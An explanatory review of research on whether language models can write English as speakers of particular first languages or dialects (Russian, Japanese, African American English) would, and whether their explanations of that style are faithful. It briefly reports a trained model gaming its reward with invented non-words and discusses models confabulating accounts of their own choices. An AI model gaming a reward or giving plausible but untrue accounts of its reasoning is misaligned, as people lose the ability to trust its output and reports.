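# Can language models write in a requested non-native or dialect style, and explain the style they used?

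## What does the request ask of a model, and what would count as success?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time, after training on a very large collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. By default they answer in Standard English, the variety that schools teach, but a user can ask for another style. A teacher preparing an exercise might type, "Write this as a Russian speaker with intermediate English would." A novelist might want a line of dialogue in African American English (AAE), a variety that mainly African Americans speak. Either of them can then ask the chatbot to explain what it did and why.

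The user first asks for a text that resembles the writing of a real group of people, then asks for a true account of that text and how the model produced it. A model may do one task well and the other badly, so each needs its own standard of success.

### Transfer, including the part that leaves no error

A person's first language (L1) is the one they grew up with, and a second language (L2) is one they learned later. Transfer is the influence of the L1 on how someone uses the L2. *Dango* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I went to library", which a Japanese speaker may write because Japanese has no articles ("a" and "the"). A French speaker may write "I drink always coffee in the morning", putting the adverb where French would. A German speaker may write "I live here since three years", because German uses the present tense for a state that began in the past and still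 holds.

Russian has no articles, but Russian speakers still use most of the articles that English requires, so a convincing imitation of their English would omit only some, in the places where learners tend to omit them. *Definite and indefinite article accuracy in learner English* (Derkach and Alexopoulou, 2023) analysed 660 pieces of homework from an online language school, a quarter of them by Russians, at levels from elementary to upper intermediate. Its statistical model predicted that Russian speakers supply "a" correctly in 73% of the places that need it. For "the", the figure was 82% with singular nouns such as "book", 66% with plurals and 55% with mass nouns such as "wine". Learners also dropped "the" more often when a modifier came before a singular noun, as in "the advertising company", than when the noun stood alone, as in "the company".

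The grammar of a learner's first language is also not enough to predict the learner's habits. Chinese has no articles and Portuguese does, yet the Chinese speakers in the same data performed much like the Brazilians. In *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power*, Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2016) examined the general question using 1,228 exam essays by speakers of 14 languages. Of the 20 most common structural error types, 16 varied with the writer's first language, and missing articles and similar words ("I went for interview") varied most. Using a database of the world's grammars to predict each group's mix of errors reduced the average prediction error modestly, by about a fifth, compared with assuming that the group errs like the average of the others. Learners seem to make many of their errors whatever their background, so a text can pass as learner English without resembling the English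 of Russian speakers.

Transfer can also change how often someone uses a perfectly correct form. Overuse means using a form more than native writers do. French-speaking learners of English, for instance, lean on "indeed", "in fact" and "moreover" and make less use of "however" and "therefore". Each sentence may be faultless, and the habit shows only in a count over many texts. (Whether French is the source of the habit is a further question, which the count alone cannot settle.)

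Avoidance is the opposite habit, in which the learner keeps from using a structure that has no parallel in the first language. The classic case is Schachter's 1974 study of relative clauses, such as "that I read" in "the book that I read". She argued that Chinese and Japanese learners found these clauses hard and therefore avoided them, a difficulty that a count of errors would miss. Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman reexamined her figures in *A second language classic reconsidered* (1992) and concluded that they neither prove nor disprove avoidance. A low count may also mean that the learner has never encountered the structure or that the topic gave little occasion to use it.

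This matters a lot for the teacher's request, because a model that drops some articles from fluent native prose but keeps the relative clauses and idioms has imitated only the errors a teacher would correct.

### Why a dialect is a different request

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own consistent rules. "She fun" follows a rule of African American English (AAE) under which speakers can omit a form of "to be", which linguists call copula deletion. "I went to library" also lacks a word that Standard English requires, but here the omission is an error by a learner trying to use Standard English.

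The rule has limits. Since the work of the sociolinguist William Labov around 1970, linguists have known that AAE speakers can leave the verb out roughly where Standard English speakers can shorten it. "She's fun" shortens, and so "she fun" is possible. Nobody shortens the last word of "that's how she is", and AAE speakers keep the verb there. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, describe four further features:

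- habitual "be", which marks a repeated action ("he be walking to school");
- a missing "-s" on the verb ("when he come down here");
- "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing");
- multiple negation, in which two or more negative words express a single negation.

A model can therefore make mistakes in AAE. For example, "He be walking to school right now" uses the habitual "be" for a single event. A scorer who counts departures from Standard English would rate that sentence as good dialect, but an AAE speaker would probably find it odd.

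Frequency matters here as much as it does with Russian articles. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, and a linguist marked the five features by hand. Thirty-seven of the stretches contained none of them. An imitation with a feature in every clause would be closer to the stereotype than to most of the recorded speakers. Speakers also vary by region, generation and situation, so "write this in AAE" doesn't specify whose AAE the user wants.

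### How a model gets from probabilities to a style

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given all the words so far. (Strictly these are pieces of words.) The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers often restate the probability as surprisal, which Aoyama and Schneider (2024), in *Modeling Nonnative Sentence Processing with L2 Language Models*, define as the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

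surprisal(word) = −log P(word | preceding words)

Suppose that after "I went to" a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 and "library" a probability of 1/128. Their surprisals, in base-2 logarithms, are 1 bit and 7 bits. The user's request is part of the preceding words, so "as a Russian speaker would" can make "library" more likely after "I went to". For the model to imitate a learner well, the request has to shift thousands of such probabilities by the right amounts.

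This also explains how a model can describe a pattern but fail to use it. Its training text includes statements in grammar books, teaching guides and forum posts that Russian has no articles. Training on those statements makes the model likely to repeat them when asked about Russian. It need not make "the" any less likely after "I went to", because the model learned what follows that phrase mostly from ordinary English prose. Developers then train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly, which are mostly in tidy Standard English. For AAE, De Timmerman and colleagues report that the model best at detecting the dialect's features produced the fewest of them.

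Some researchers try to give a model something closer to a first language. Aoyama and Schneider trained small models on one language and then on English, and Matta and colleagues did the same on a larger scale with Japanese. In such a model, the earlier training can shape the English directly, much as an L1 does in a person. A commercial chatbot, by contrast, has learned dozens of languages together and imitates a Russian speaker because it is instructed to. The text may look the same in both cases, but the true explanation of why the model wrote it differs.

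### Ways to judge an imitation

The most direct method is to count features in the model's text and compare the counts with those in a learner corpus, a collection of texts or recordings by real learners, labelled with their first language and often their level. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, tested the teacher's kind of request for seven Asian first languages. They counted how often each of eight features appeared, including tense agreement, modal verbs such as "might", and words such as "she" that refer back to someone already mentioned. They left correctness for later work. Matta and colleagues reused seven of the eight features and added the error rate, the share of a feature's appearances that are wrong. Frequency counts can reveal overuse and possible avoidance, while the error rate measures visible mistakes.

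Someone then has to boil the counts down to a single distance, and the choice of formula matters. Matta and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p log(p/m)

The divergence is zero when the proportions are identical. If learners get 10% of their tenses and 20% of their collocations wrong, and a model gets 20% and 40% wrong, both have a ratio of one to two, so the divergence is zero although the model errs twice as often. For error rates, the study therefore also uses the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of all the values. Here it is 30/90, or one third.

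Even a perfect score on both would cover only the features that someone chose to count, and it would not measure where the errors fall. A model could make errors in 27% of the places that need "a", the rate predicted for the Russian learners, but scatter them at random.

A second possibility is to run the text through an automatic classifier. Native language identification trains a program on essays by writers whose first language is known, until it can predict the first language of other writers. If the program labels the imitation "Russian", the imitation has something in common with essays by Russian speakers, but that could be a mention of Moscow rather than a feature of style. Exaggeration doesn't lower the score either, since a caricature is often easier to classify than real learner writing.

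Many recent studies use another language model as judge because it is cheap and can mark features that simple programs miss, but the judge also makes errors. When three annotators checked a sample of GPT-4o's markings for Gao and colleagues, they accepted 84.1%. The team then improved the instructions for the features that had caused trouble. This kind of check can easily miss features that the judge failed to mark. GPT-4o was also one of the five models whose imitations the study scored, and a model may have the same weaknesses when judging as when writing.

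Finally, people who speak the variety can judge the writing, and only they can say whether a line of AAE sounds like anyone they know or mocks them. But their ratings mix accuracy with approval. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE-speaking evaluators rated chatbots lower as the density of AAE features rose. The lower ratings may reflect dislike of machines talking that way as much as faults in the grammar. Learner English has no native speakers to consult. Experienced teachers are perhaps the nearest substitute, but they are most familiar with the errors they correct, which again leaves out overuse and avoidance.

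### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose the model writes "I went to library" for the teacher, then explains, "I left out 'the' before 'library' because Russian has no articles." This is a self-explanation, a model's statement about its own output or how it produced it. It contains three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One claim in a model's explanation is about the text, such as that a sentence omits an article. This claim is true if the article is missing and Standard English requires one there, which anyone with the passage and a grammar reference can check. Checking a claim about quantity, such as "I kept the vocabulary simple", also requires a comparison text. A list of features can be accurate and still leave out the most conspicuous one.

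The next claim is that a Russian speaker would tend to do this because of Russian. Russian lacks articles, but that alone does not show transfer. Murakami and Alexopoulou, in *L1 Influence on the Acquisition Order of English Grammatical Morphemes*, adopt three tests from the linguist Scott Jarvis. Speakers of the same first language should behave alike, they should differ from speakers of other first languages, and the difference should correspond to something in the first language itself. For example, Japanese learners master the English possessive "'s" early, and Japanese has a particle, "no", with a similar function. Gilquin, who studied how French speakers use "even if", likewise bases the diagnosis of transfer on several comparisons between the first language, the target language and the learners' English.

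An explanation can sound expert and still fail these tests. If learners of every background make an error equally often, attributing it to the writer's Russian doesn't explain it. Looking at a single feature may also be too narrow. *Linguistic distance and crosslinguistic influence in the L2 and L3 acquisition* (Alexopoulou and Gil, 2026) proposes comparing whole grammars as well as individual features. The boundaries between backgrounds can also be blurred. By one measure, the Japanese-trained model of Matta and colleagues had a pattern of errors closer to that of Korean learners than Japanese learners. For a dialect, the claim about background is true if the feature belongs to the variety and its speakers would use it in that sentence.

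The last claim is about what inside the model caused the wording, which can't be determined by reading the text. "Because Russian has no articles" is true in this sense only if something to do with Russian made the model skip "the". Researchers can test this by replacing "a Russian speaker" with "a Spanish speaker", whose language does have articles, keeping the rest of the request the same, and generating the passage many times. If the model omits "the" just as often, it was probably producing generic learner English, and its explanation was wrong about why it omitted the word, even if the linguistics was sound. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can also test the cause by changing those directly.

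Faithfulness is the degree to which a self-explanation gives the real causes of the output. An unfaithful explanation may be confabulation, which is a plausible account of one's own choices given without access to their causes and without intent to deceive. A model trained on many textbooks about Russian learners has plenty of material for such an account. The causes of human learners' choices can be unclear too. When Russians in Derkach and Alexopoulou's corpus correctly wrote a noun without an article, the researchers could not tell whether the learners knew the rule or had left out the article as usual and happened to be right.

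Introspection is a higher bar than faithfulness because the self-report must be true and must arise because it is true, rather than from general knowledge or guesswork. A linguist who saw only the teacher's request and the finished sentence would also guess that "Russian" caused the missing "the", and might well be right. A model that gives the same correct answer may have inferred it the same way. Evidence of introspection has to come from cases where the model reports the causes of its own output better than an equally informed outsider could, an advantage researchers call privileged access.

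## Can a model write English as a speaker of a given first language would?

Prompting can make a model's fluent English more like that of real learners, and at least one recent model gets fairly close. In a June 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5 resembled Japanese learners both in how often it used certain features and in how often it got them wrong. It is much less clear whether it wrote like Japanese speakers in particular, because the tests so far can't easily distinguish that from a good imitation of learners with a different first language.

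### Seven first languages and five models

Gao and colleagues took their human data from ICNALE, a corpus of Asian learners' English. They used interview transcripts from speakers of Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Urdu. They compared these with 2,600 dialogues written by five 2024 models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

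Three of the eight features are number agreement ("100 cars"), tense agreement ("I did a task yesterday") and subject-verb agreement ("she is"). The other five are modal verbs, quantifiers and numerals such as "some" and "ten", nouns and verbs that usually go together such as "drive a car", words that refer back to someone or something, and speech acts such as requests.

The prompts were much more detailed than "write as a Japanese speaker would". Each included a conversation of at least 20 turns in the first language, an English translation, and an analysis of the language's traits. The Malay analysis had ten points, including particles, levels of politeness and naming the topic before commenting on it. The prompts also described an intermediate to upper-intermediate speaker who makes mistakes such as "He have", says "thing for fixing paper" instead of "stapler", and fills pauses with "um"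 and "how to say", and they included a sample interview with an imaginary learner from Hong Kong. As a baseline, each model wrote dialogues without valid information about a first language.

The distance between human and model rests on mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Y stands for a speaker's use of one feature, D for the English the speaker has met, X for a real learner's knowledge of the first language, and X′ for whatever the prompted model has in its place:

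d = I(X; Y | D) − I(X′; Y | D)

The first term is how much a real learner's first language helps to predict the use of the feature, over and above the English the learner has met. The second term is the same quantity for the model. Gao and colleagues derive this from the surprisal formula in the previous section, so d is also the extra surprisal, on average, of someone who predicts the learner's English from the model's version of the first language. A small d means a close imitation. (Taken literally, the formula has a gap. A first language could be equally informative about both groups while pushing them in opposite directions, and d would still be zero. It helps that Gao and colleagues also plot the distributions themselves.)

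These are GPT-4o's distances for two of the seven languages, without and with the first-language prompt:

| Feature | Japanese, without | Japanese, with | Mandarin, without | Mandarin, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| Tense agreement | 0.305 | 0.031 | 0.208 | 0.028 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.685 | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.133 |
| Modal verbs | 0.321 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
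| Quantifiers and numerals | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| Noun–verb pairings | 0.185 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 0.037 |
| Reference words | 0.695 | 0.183 | 0.530 | 0.261 |
| Speech acts | 1.894 | 1.154 | 1.175 | 0.618 |

The prompt brought each of the five models closer to real learners in more than half of the 56 combinations of seven languages and eight features. DeepSeek-V3 improved in 49, GPT-4o in 45, Qwen in 40, the larger Llama in 34 and the smaller Llama in 31, only slightly more than half. For Japanese, the distance from learners in tense agreement fell to about a tenth of what it had been. For Cantonese, however, the smallest model moved away from learners on six of the eight features.

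Quantifiers and numerals are the main exception. GPT-4o got worse on them in all seven languages, and for Mandarin the distance rose from 0.028 to 0.070. Gao and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce concise conversational English, in which "We bought apples" is as good as "We bought some apples". But that should also apply to the baseline dialogues, which were closer to the learners. Perhaps the instructions about mistakes and limited vocabulary led GPT-4o to drop such words more often than learners do, although we can't tell from the distance whether it used too many or too few. Qwen improved on quantifiers in five of the seven languages, which Gao and colleagues tentatively attribute to its greater exposure to Mandarin, but one of the two languages where it got worse was Cantonese, the closest relative of Mandarin in the set.

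Speech acts remained the furthest from human use, but some of that difference may come from the situations in the dialogues rather than from language background. The learners were answering interview questions, while several of the model dialogues that Gao and colleagues print show situations where people naturally make more requests and suggestions, such as shopping for detergent or choosing a holiday with friends.

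### What the prompt gave away

Gao and colleagues gave the model the traits, sample dialogues and typical mistakes, and did not test how much each contributed. Their results therefore don't show how well a model would do if a user only named a first language.

Some of the output echoes examples in the prompt. The instructions offered "how to say" as a filler phrase, and it appears in the printed samples for Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay and Urdu. In the Cantonese sample, a shopper asks for a "cleaning thing", which closely resembles the prompt's "thing for fixing paper". Real learners do use such phrases, but when the same one appears in samples for languages as different as Mandarin, Malay and Urdu, the prompt is a more likely source than the languages.

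The distances also measure only how often a feature appears. "She have" and "she has" each count as one subject-verb pairing, so a model could match the learners' frequency while making far too many mistakes, or none. GPT-4o did the marking, and roughly one in six of its marks was wrong in the human check described in the previous section. Small changes, such as the drop from 0.167 to 0.156 for Malay tense agreement, therefore mean very little.

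Gao and colleagues also read 30 dialogues per language and picked out examples that fit the requested background. For Urdu, which puts the verb last, they quote GPT-4o's "Lahore University I study". But the longer Urdu sample in the same paper has "I study at Lahore University", in normal English order. Such examples show that a model can produce a pattern, but only a count would show whether it does so as often as learners do. The models also wrote both sides of each conversation, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would maintain the style in a long exchange with a real person.

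### A model that learned Japanese first

Matta and colleagues built a model that learned English as a second language, instead of prompting a fluent model to imitate a non-native speaker. They trained the model, called Dango, from scratch on Japanese text. It is small, with 1.8 billion parameters.

Keeping English out was difficult because Japanese web pages contain a lot of it, including whole translated documents and vocabulary lists. The researchers removed every line with more than four English words in a row, along with other lines heavy in English, and discarded documents that lost too many lines. The remaining English was the kind people in Japan see anyway, such as brand names and "ok".

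They checked the result with pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, where guessing gives 50%. Dango chose the grammatical one about 65% of the time, whereas an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered pages reached almost 92%. So a model supposedly trained only on Japanese can learn a lot of English by accident.

Dango then learned from about 8,900 short English lessons generated by GPT-5.2. Each one explained a word in Japanese and gave an example sentence with a translation and usage notes. Dango could then translate simple Japanese sentences, but made mistakes many teachers would recognise, such as "I like dance", "I watch TV at evening" and "The dog attack my leg". It also translated a Japanese idiom for "is educational" word by word, producing "This TV shows is studying".

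Matta and colleagues compared Dango's translations with essays by Japanese learners in ICNALE, and did the same for five other models:

- the unfiltered twin, which took the same English lessons;
- llm-jp-3, a model of the same size trained on Japanese, English and other languages, which also took the lessons;
- llm-jp-3.1-instruct, a relative of llm-jp-3 that follows instructions, which they prompted to write like a learner;
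- GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, which they prompted with an adapted version of the instructions from Gao and colleagues.

They scored usage frequency with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and error rates with both Jensen–Shannon and the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity. Jensen–Shannon compares only proportions, so it shows whether the errors fall on the right features, while Bray–Curtis also depends on the number of errors.

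Jensen–Shannon divergences tend to look small. With natural logarithms, the divergence between a text that splits two features 50–50 and one that splits them 64–36 is about 0.01. In the table below, lower values are closer to the Japanese learners.

| Model | Usage frequency (Jensen–Shannon) | Error rate (Jensen–Shannon) | Error rate (Bray–Curtis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dango | 0.0104 | 0.0110 | 0.2467 |
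| Unfiltered twin | 0.0176 | 0.0304 | 0.2502 |
| llm-jp-3 | 0.0249 | 0.0487 | 0.6982 |
| llm-jp-3.1-instruct | 0.0346 | 0.0658 | 0.8523 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0028 | 0.0374 | 0.5295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0084 | 0.0191 | 0.1925 |

GPT-4o's results show why one measure isn't enough. The model used the seven features in almost the same proportions as the learners, which is the kind of success Gao and colleagues measured, but it made far more mistakes with them. A teacher who handed out its text as typical intermediate work would give the class an exaggerated picture of how often intermediate learners make these mistakes.

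The small instruction-following model had the opposite problem and made hardly any errors, even though its prompt described the errors in detail. The prompt, written in Japanese, covered all seven features that the researchers would later score and gave a sample mistake for nearly every one, such as "Yesterday, I go to the store".

GPT-5.5 had the lowest Bray–Curtis score and came second on the other two measures. Dango had the most human-like pattern of errors. The unfiltered version of Dango had nearly the same Bray–Curtis score but almost three times the divergence in error pattern, so the filtering seems to have changed which features Dango got wrong more than how many errors it made.

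The rankings changed when Matta and colleagues repeated the comparison using spoken interviews of Japanese learners as the human sample. GPT-4o dropped from first to fourth on usage and rose from fourth to first on error pattern. GPT-5.5 was the only model to come first or second on all three measures both times, so its result is the most trustworthy of the six. The tables give no margins of error, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Dango is too small to pick a clear winner.

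The whole comparison calls for caution. The learners wrote essays on a topic, while the models translated single sentences from Japanese. A learner who is unsure of a structure can avoid it in an essay but has much less freedom to do so when translating a given sentence, so translation is a poor test of avoidance. Translation also gives the model Japanese wording to follow, which encourages literal renderings like "is studying". GPT-4o both marked where each feature occurred and judged whether its use was correct, but the human check by Gao and colleagues was on the marking.

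A model can match learners' overall error rate while making different kinds of errors. In *SWIM* (2026), which concerns student essays at set proficiency levels, Claude came near the grammatical error rate of weak essays, but mainly by making too many spelling and capitalization mistakes, and its sentences were much simpler than the students'. For *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues had a model draft beginner and intermediate phrasings of a few short instructions, then edited the drafts by hand to make them sound natural. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) proposes training models on essays with the learners' errors marked.

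### Japanese errors, or any learner's errors?

A model that ignored the word "Japanese" in the prompt and wrote like a generic learner of English could still score well in both studies, because generic learner English is closer to Japanese learners' English than fluent prose is.

The drop in distance that Gao and colleagues report relative to their baseline may only mean that the model began to write like a learner. The baseline received no valid information about a first language, and the English sample they print is a fluent chat between two native speakers planning a trip to the beach. A better control would be to prompt for a learner without naming a first language, or to compare the "Thai" dialogues with Japanese learners' English.

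For the same reason, the large improvement in tense agreement is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues' plots of the human data show that all seven groups of learners used this feature in roughly the same way, so a model that matches the Japanese speakers on it will roughly match the Thai and Urdu speakers too. Subject–verb agreement is more informative because Japanese and Korean learners differed more from native speakers on it. GPT-4o's distance for Japanese on this feature fell from 0.685 to 0.160.

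The samples also have a lot in common. A missing plural "-s" appears in the Thai dialogue ("Many flower"), the Korean ("Too many dates and name"), the Cantonese ("too many brand") and the Urdu ("about three year now"). Learners from all these backgrounds may well make that mistake, but if they do, it doesn't help distinguish one first language from another.

Matta and colleagues did make the comparison across backgrounds, although only for Dango. They measured its distance from essays by four groups of learners:

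| Learners' first language | Usage frequency (Jensen–Shannon) | Error rate (Jensen–Shannon) | Error rate (Bray–Curtis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.0104 | 0.0110 | 0.2467 |
| Korean | 0.0111 | 0.0094 | 0.1078 |
| Mandarin | 0.0140 | 0.0161 | 0.3509 |
| Thai | 0.0155 | 0.0221 | 0.1272 |

Dango's usage is closest to that of Japanese learners, followed by Korean, Mandarin and Thai learners. One would expect this order from the grammars, since Korean, like Japanese, puts the verb last and marks the roles of nouns with particles, while Thai has little in common with either. Dango's pattern of errors is slightly closer to that of Korean learners than Japanese ones, which Matta and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two languages.

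That explanation doesn't account for the last column, where Dango is about twice as far from Japanese learners as from Thai learners. This is probably because Bray–Curtis is sensitive to the total number of errors. If the Thai learners in the sample made about as many mistakes as Dango, they would score as close to it, whatever the source of the mistakes. In the spoken interviews, which covered seven groups, Japanese learners were again closest on usage, but Korean learners were closest in error pattern and Mandarin speakers on Bray–Curtis.

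So Dango's choice of features looks somewhat Japanese, and its errors look at best like those of an East Asian learner. There is no such table for GPT-4o or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's good scores against Japanese learners may reflect either knowledge of Japanese speakers' English or a general skill at writing imperfect English.

### Errors that point to Russian

Some mistakes are much more telling than others. Kharlamova and Proskurina (2026), in *RILEC*, worked with essays by Russian students and sorted errors with a visible source in Russian into five kinds:

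- expressions copied word for word, such as "prepared for every of us";
- a wrong choice between two English words that share one Russian equivalent, as in "The distance can be overcame by the train", where Russian has the same verb for overcoming a challenge and covering a distance;
- Russian uses of tense, such as "In 1999 the share decreases" in the description of a graph;
- Russian words in English letters, such as "cassa" for "cashier";
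- grammatical forms carried over from Russian, such as "$5 billions".

The list leaves out missing articles, the first feature most people would think of for the teacher's request, because speakers of many languages drop them. Confusing "overcome" with "cover" is rarer, but it points far more strongly to Russian or a close relative. Experts can agree on such cases. When four Russian-speaking linguists independently marked 500 sentences, each pair reached a Cohen's kappa between 0.72 and 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

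To get more examples, Kharlamova and Proskurina gave three chatbots sentences containing such errors, ten at a time, and asked for new sentences with the same mistakes. An expert checked 40 results from each. Claude 2 succeeded in 38 cases and Mistral in half, while GPT-3.5 produced no sentences with errors. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are weak evidence of what chatbots can do now. The task was also easier than the teacher's, because the model was given the Russian error and only had to build a new sentence around it, without having to come up with "overcome the distance" as something a Russian might write.

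The ranking reversed when the same models had to find and classify interference errors in real sentences. Mistral got all 40 right, whereas Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 each got fewer than ten. Claude 2 could write the errors reliably but was poor at identifying them, so a user could not have judged one ability from the other.

Kharlamova and Proskurina trained a smaller model for each of five types of error, and three of the models worked. The transliteration model learned to produce odd-looking words because they earned a reward, including strings such as "dramatost" and "alhtejut's", which aren't Russian in any alphabet. The tense model put verbs in a form that might have been wrong in another sentence, but it didn't supply a context that made the form wrong. For these two types, the researchers used simple rules instead, such as changing the verb to the present tense in sentences that mention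 a year.

Their final product is a program that highlights interference errors in a text. Running a similar program on a chatbot's "Russian" English could show what share of the errors have a Russian source, which would separate a Russian imitation from a generic one better than counting missing articles. The program's F1 score, which combines how many of the errors it finds with how many of its alarms are correct, is currently 97 out of 100 for transliterated words but only 33 for copied expressions, which are probably the hardest for a careless imitator to fake. Kharlamova and Proskurina also report that GPT-5 and a recent Claude raise many false alarms on this task in early tests, so using a chatbot instead isn't yet a solution.

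### Could a program guess the requested language?

Native language identification offers a more general test, and the programs that do it are now very good on real learners. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 identified the writer's first language in 91.7% of essays from a standard set, without any training examples. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, found a method that bears directly on imitation. They put a sentence in front of each essay, "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text", and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the words of the essay:

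score(language) = Σ log P(word | opening sentence naming the language, preceding words)

They repeated this with each candidate language in the opening sentence and chose the language with the highest score. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they correctly identified the writer's first language for 96.0% of 900 exam essays and 92.0% of 450 shorter essays, with nine first languages in each set. They did so for 84.1% of 270 transcripts of spoken English, which covered six first languages. The exam essays may have been in Llama's training data, but the other two collections were not public when the model came out.

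A model uses these same probabilities when it writes. If naming Japanese makes a real Japanese speaker's essay more probable than naming Turkish does, the model has learned something about how Japanese speakers write English, and a user's request can draw on it. This is probably the best available evidence that models, at least in one family, have this knowledge.

A model's ability to identify a writer's first language isn't evidence that it can write well as a speaker of that language, because identification requires only that the right language score higher than the others. In a hypothetical case, Russian learners leave out "the" in 18% of the places that need it, while a model leaves it out 3% of the time when the prompt mentions Russian and 2% when it mentions Spanish. Over a few hundred words, many small differences like this add up to a confident and correct identification. But the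 same model, asked to write as a Russian speaker, would include nearly every article.

Uluslu and colleagues also found that asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama directly for the writer's first language gave the right answer only about half as often as comparing probabilities did. So a model's answer to a direct question can fail to reflect information in its probabilities.

Uluslu and colleagues tested only texts by real learners, and nobody appears to have published the same test on learner English written by a model. Such a test would need to mask personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words before scoring, as theirs did, because the dialogues from Gao and colleagues mention Lahore University, "duit raya" and Kyoto food. The texts should also be reasonably long, because accuracy on real essays often rose sharply between 50 and 150 words. A success rate well above the one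 for real learners would suggest caricature.

The program that guesses the writer's first language also has to be independent of the model that wrote the text. Suppose Llama writes a text as a Japanese speaker, then scores it under "Japanese" and "Turkish" prompts. The expected difference between the two scores is D(P‖Q), the quantity inside the Jensen–Shannon formula, where P and Q are Llama's probabilities under the two prompts. D is never negative, so on average Llama will score its own text higher under "Japanese", even if no Japanese speaker has ever written anything like it. A classifier trained only on essays by people would avoid that problem.

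## Can a model write in a named dialect?

Models can turn a standard sentence into a dialect well enough that native speakers rate the result highly, but they do worse when they write freely. In a detailed study of African American English (AAE), three models used the dialect's grammatical features at the wrong rates and often after the wrong words. There is less evidence on conversation, because the main study mostly had models choose replies instead of writing them.

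### Rewriting, writing freely and replying

A model that rewrites "My brother is always working on Saturdays" in AAE can produce "My brother be working Saturdays", using the habitual "be" that marks a repeated action. The original sentence supplies the meaning, and "always" is a strong hint to use the habitual "be".

If a user asks the same model for a page of African American English about a family, the model may never use habitual "be". It now has to choose both what to say and how often to use each dialect feature, and it can fill the page with "ain't" instead.

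A model can also do well at free writing in a dialect but fail at rewriting given sentences in it. In free writing, it can avoid anything difficult, as a learner can in an essay. But to rewrite a sentence about a brother who is working this Saturday only, it has to recognise that habitual "be" doesn't fit a single occasion.

A user might write, "My brother be working Saturdays, so who can help me move?" The model has to interpret this as meaning that the brother works most Saturdays. It can then copy the construction ("He be working Sundays too?") even if it would never have produced it unprompted. It can also interpret the message correctly but reply in Standard English. That is a failure if the model is playing the user's cousin in a story, but it may be what the user wants from an assistant.

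### An atlas of English and the rules built on it

Much of the research on these tasks draws on eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) describes it as a database of 235 grammatical features in 75 varieties, compiled by 87 linguists from 175 publications. The atlas also rates how widespread each feature is in each variety.

The program Multi-VALUE turns these entries into rules and applies them one after another to a standard text. It applies a feature every time if the atlas rates it obligatory, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. It never applies a feature that is absent from the variety or has no rating. The rules cover most of the atlas, including 39 of its 47 pronoun features and 14 of its 16 negation features. The method costs little to run and is repeatable, and researchers know exactly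 which features it applied.

The fixed percentages don't describe how anyone talks, though. If a passage has room for five features, each with a 60% chance of being inserted, the program will insert three on average and none only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). In the recorded AAE conversations that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, more than a third of the stretches had none of the five features a linguist marked. The comparison is rough, because some of those stretches may have had no place for a feature. But speakers also shift their whole style with the listener and the occasion, while the program makes a separate random choice for each feature.

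Dialect conversion can produce text that is barely English. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of converting a chatbot's answer about roadside food into Australian English. Multi-VALUE changed "That sounds like an exciting adventure!" to "That sound an exciting adventure!" and "Look for places with full parking lots" to "Look places full parking lots". Trans-EnV is a newer system that gives the atlas's rules to a language model. Its output included "goodest bet" as a description of roadside restaurants. In an Irish example, it produced "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators flagged as archaic.

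Some of these faults come from the atlas. It covers only grammar, so it leaves out vocabulary such as the Irish "hot press" (a linen closet). It can record that a variety has a special plural of "you" without specifying whether that is "y'all", "youse" or "you guys", so a program may pick the wrong one. Its ratings also seem dated, or at least a poor match for national varieties. When Oh and colleagues had people from six countries rate the features again for everyday speech, the new ratings agreed with the atlas for about a third of the features on average, and for only 18% in Indian English.

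When a model's text differs from rule-made dialect, the model may therefore be right. A high count of atlas features is not a sign of quality either. *DiaLLM* (2026) points out that a text can gain these features without becoming recognisable as the dialect.

### Rewriting a sentence someone else supplies

The most favourable results come from rewriting. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate questions from 12 standard tests into AAE and into Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English. The prompt included three example translations for each dialect, taken from eWAVE. Native speakers rated 120 randomly chosen rewrites on a scale of 1 to 7 for preserving the meaning, sounding natural and matching the original's formality. Every average score was at least 6.02.

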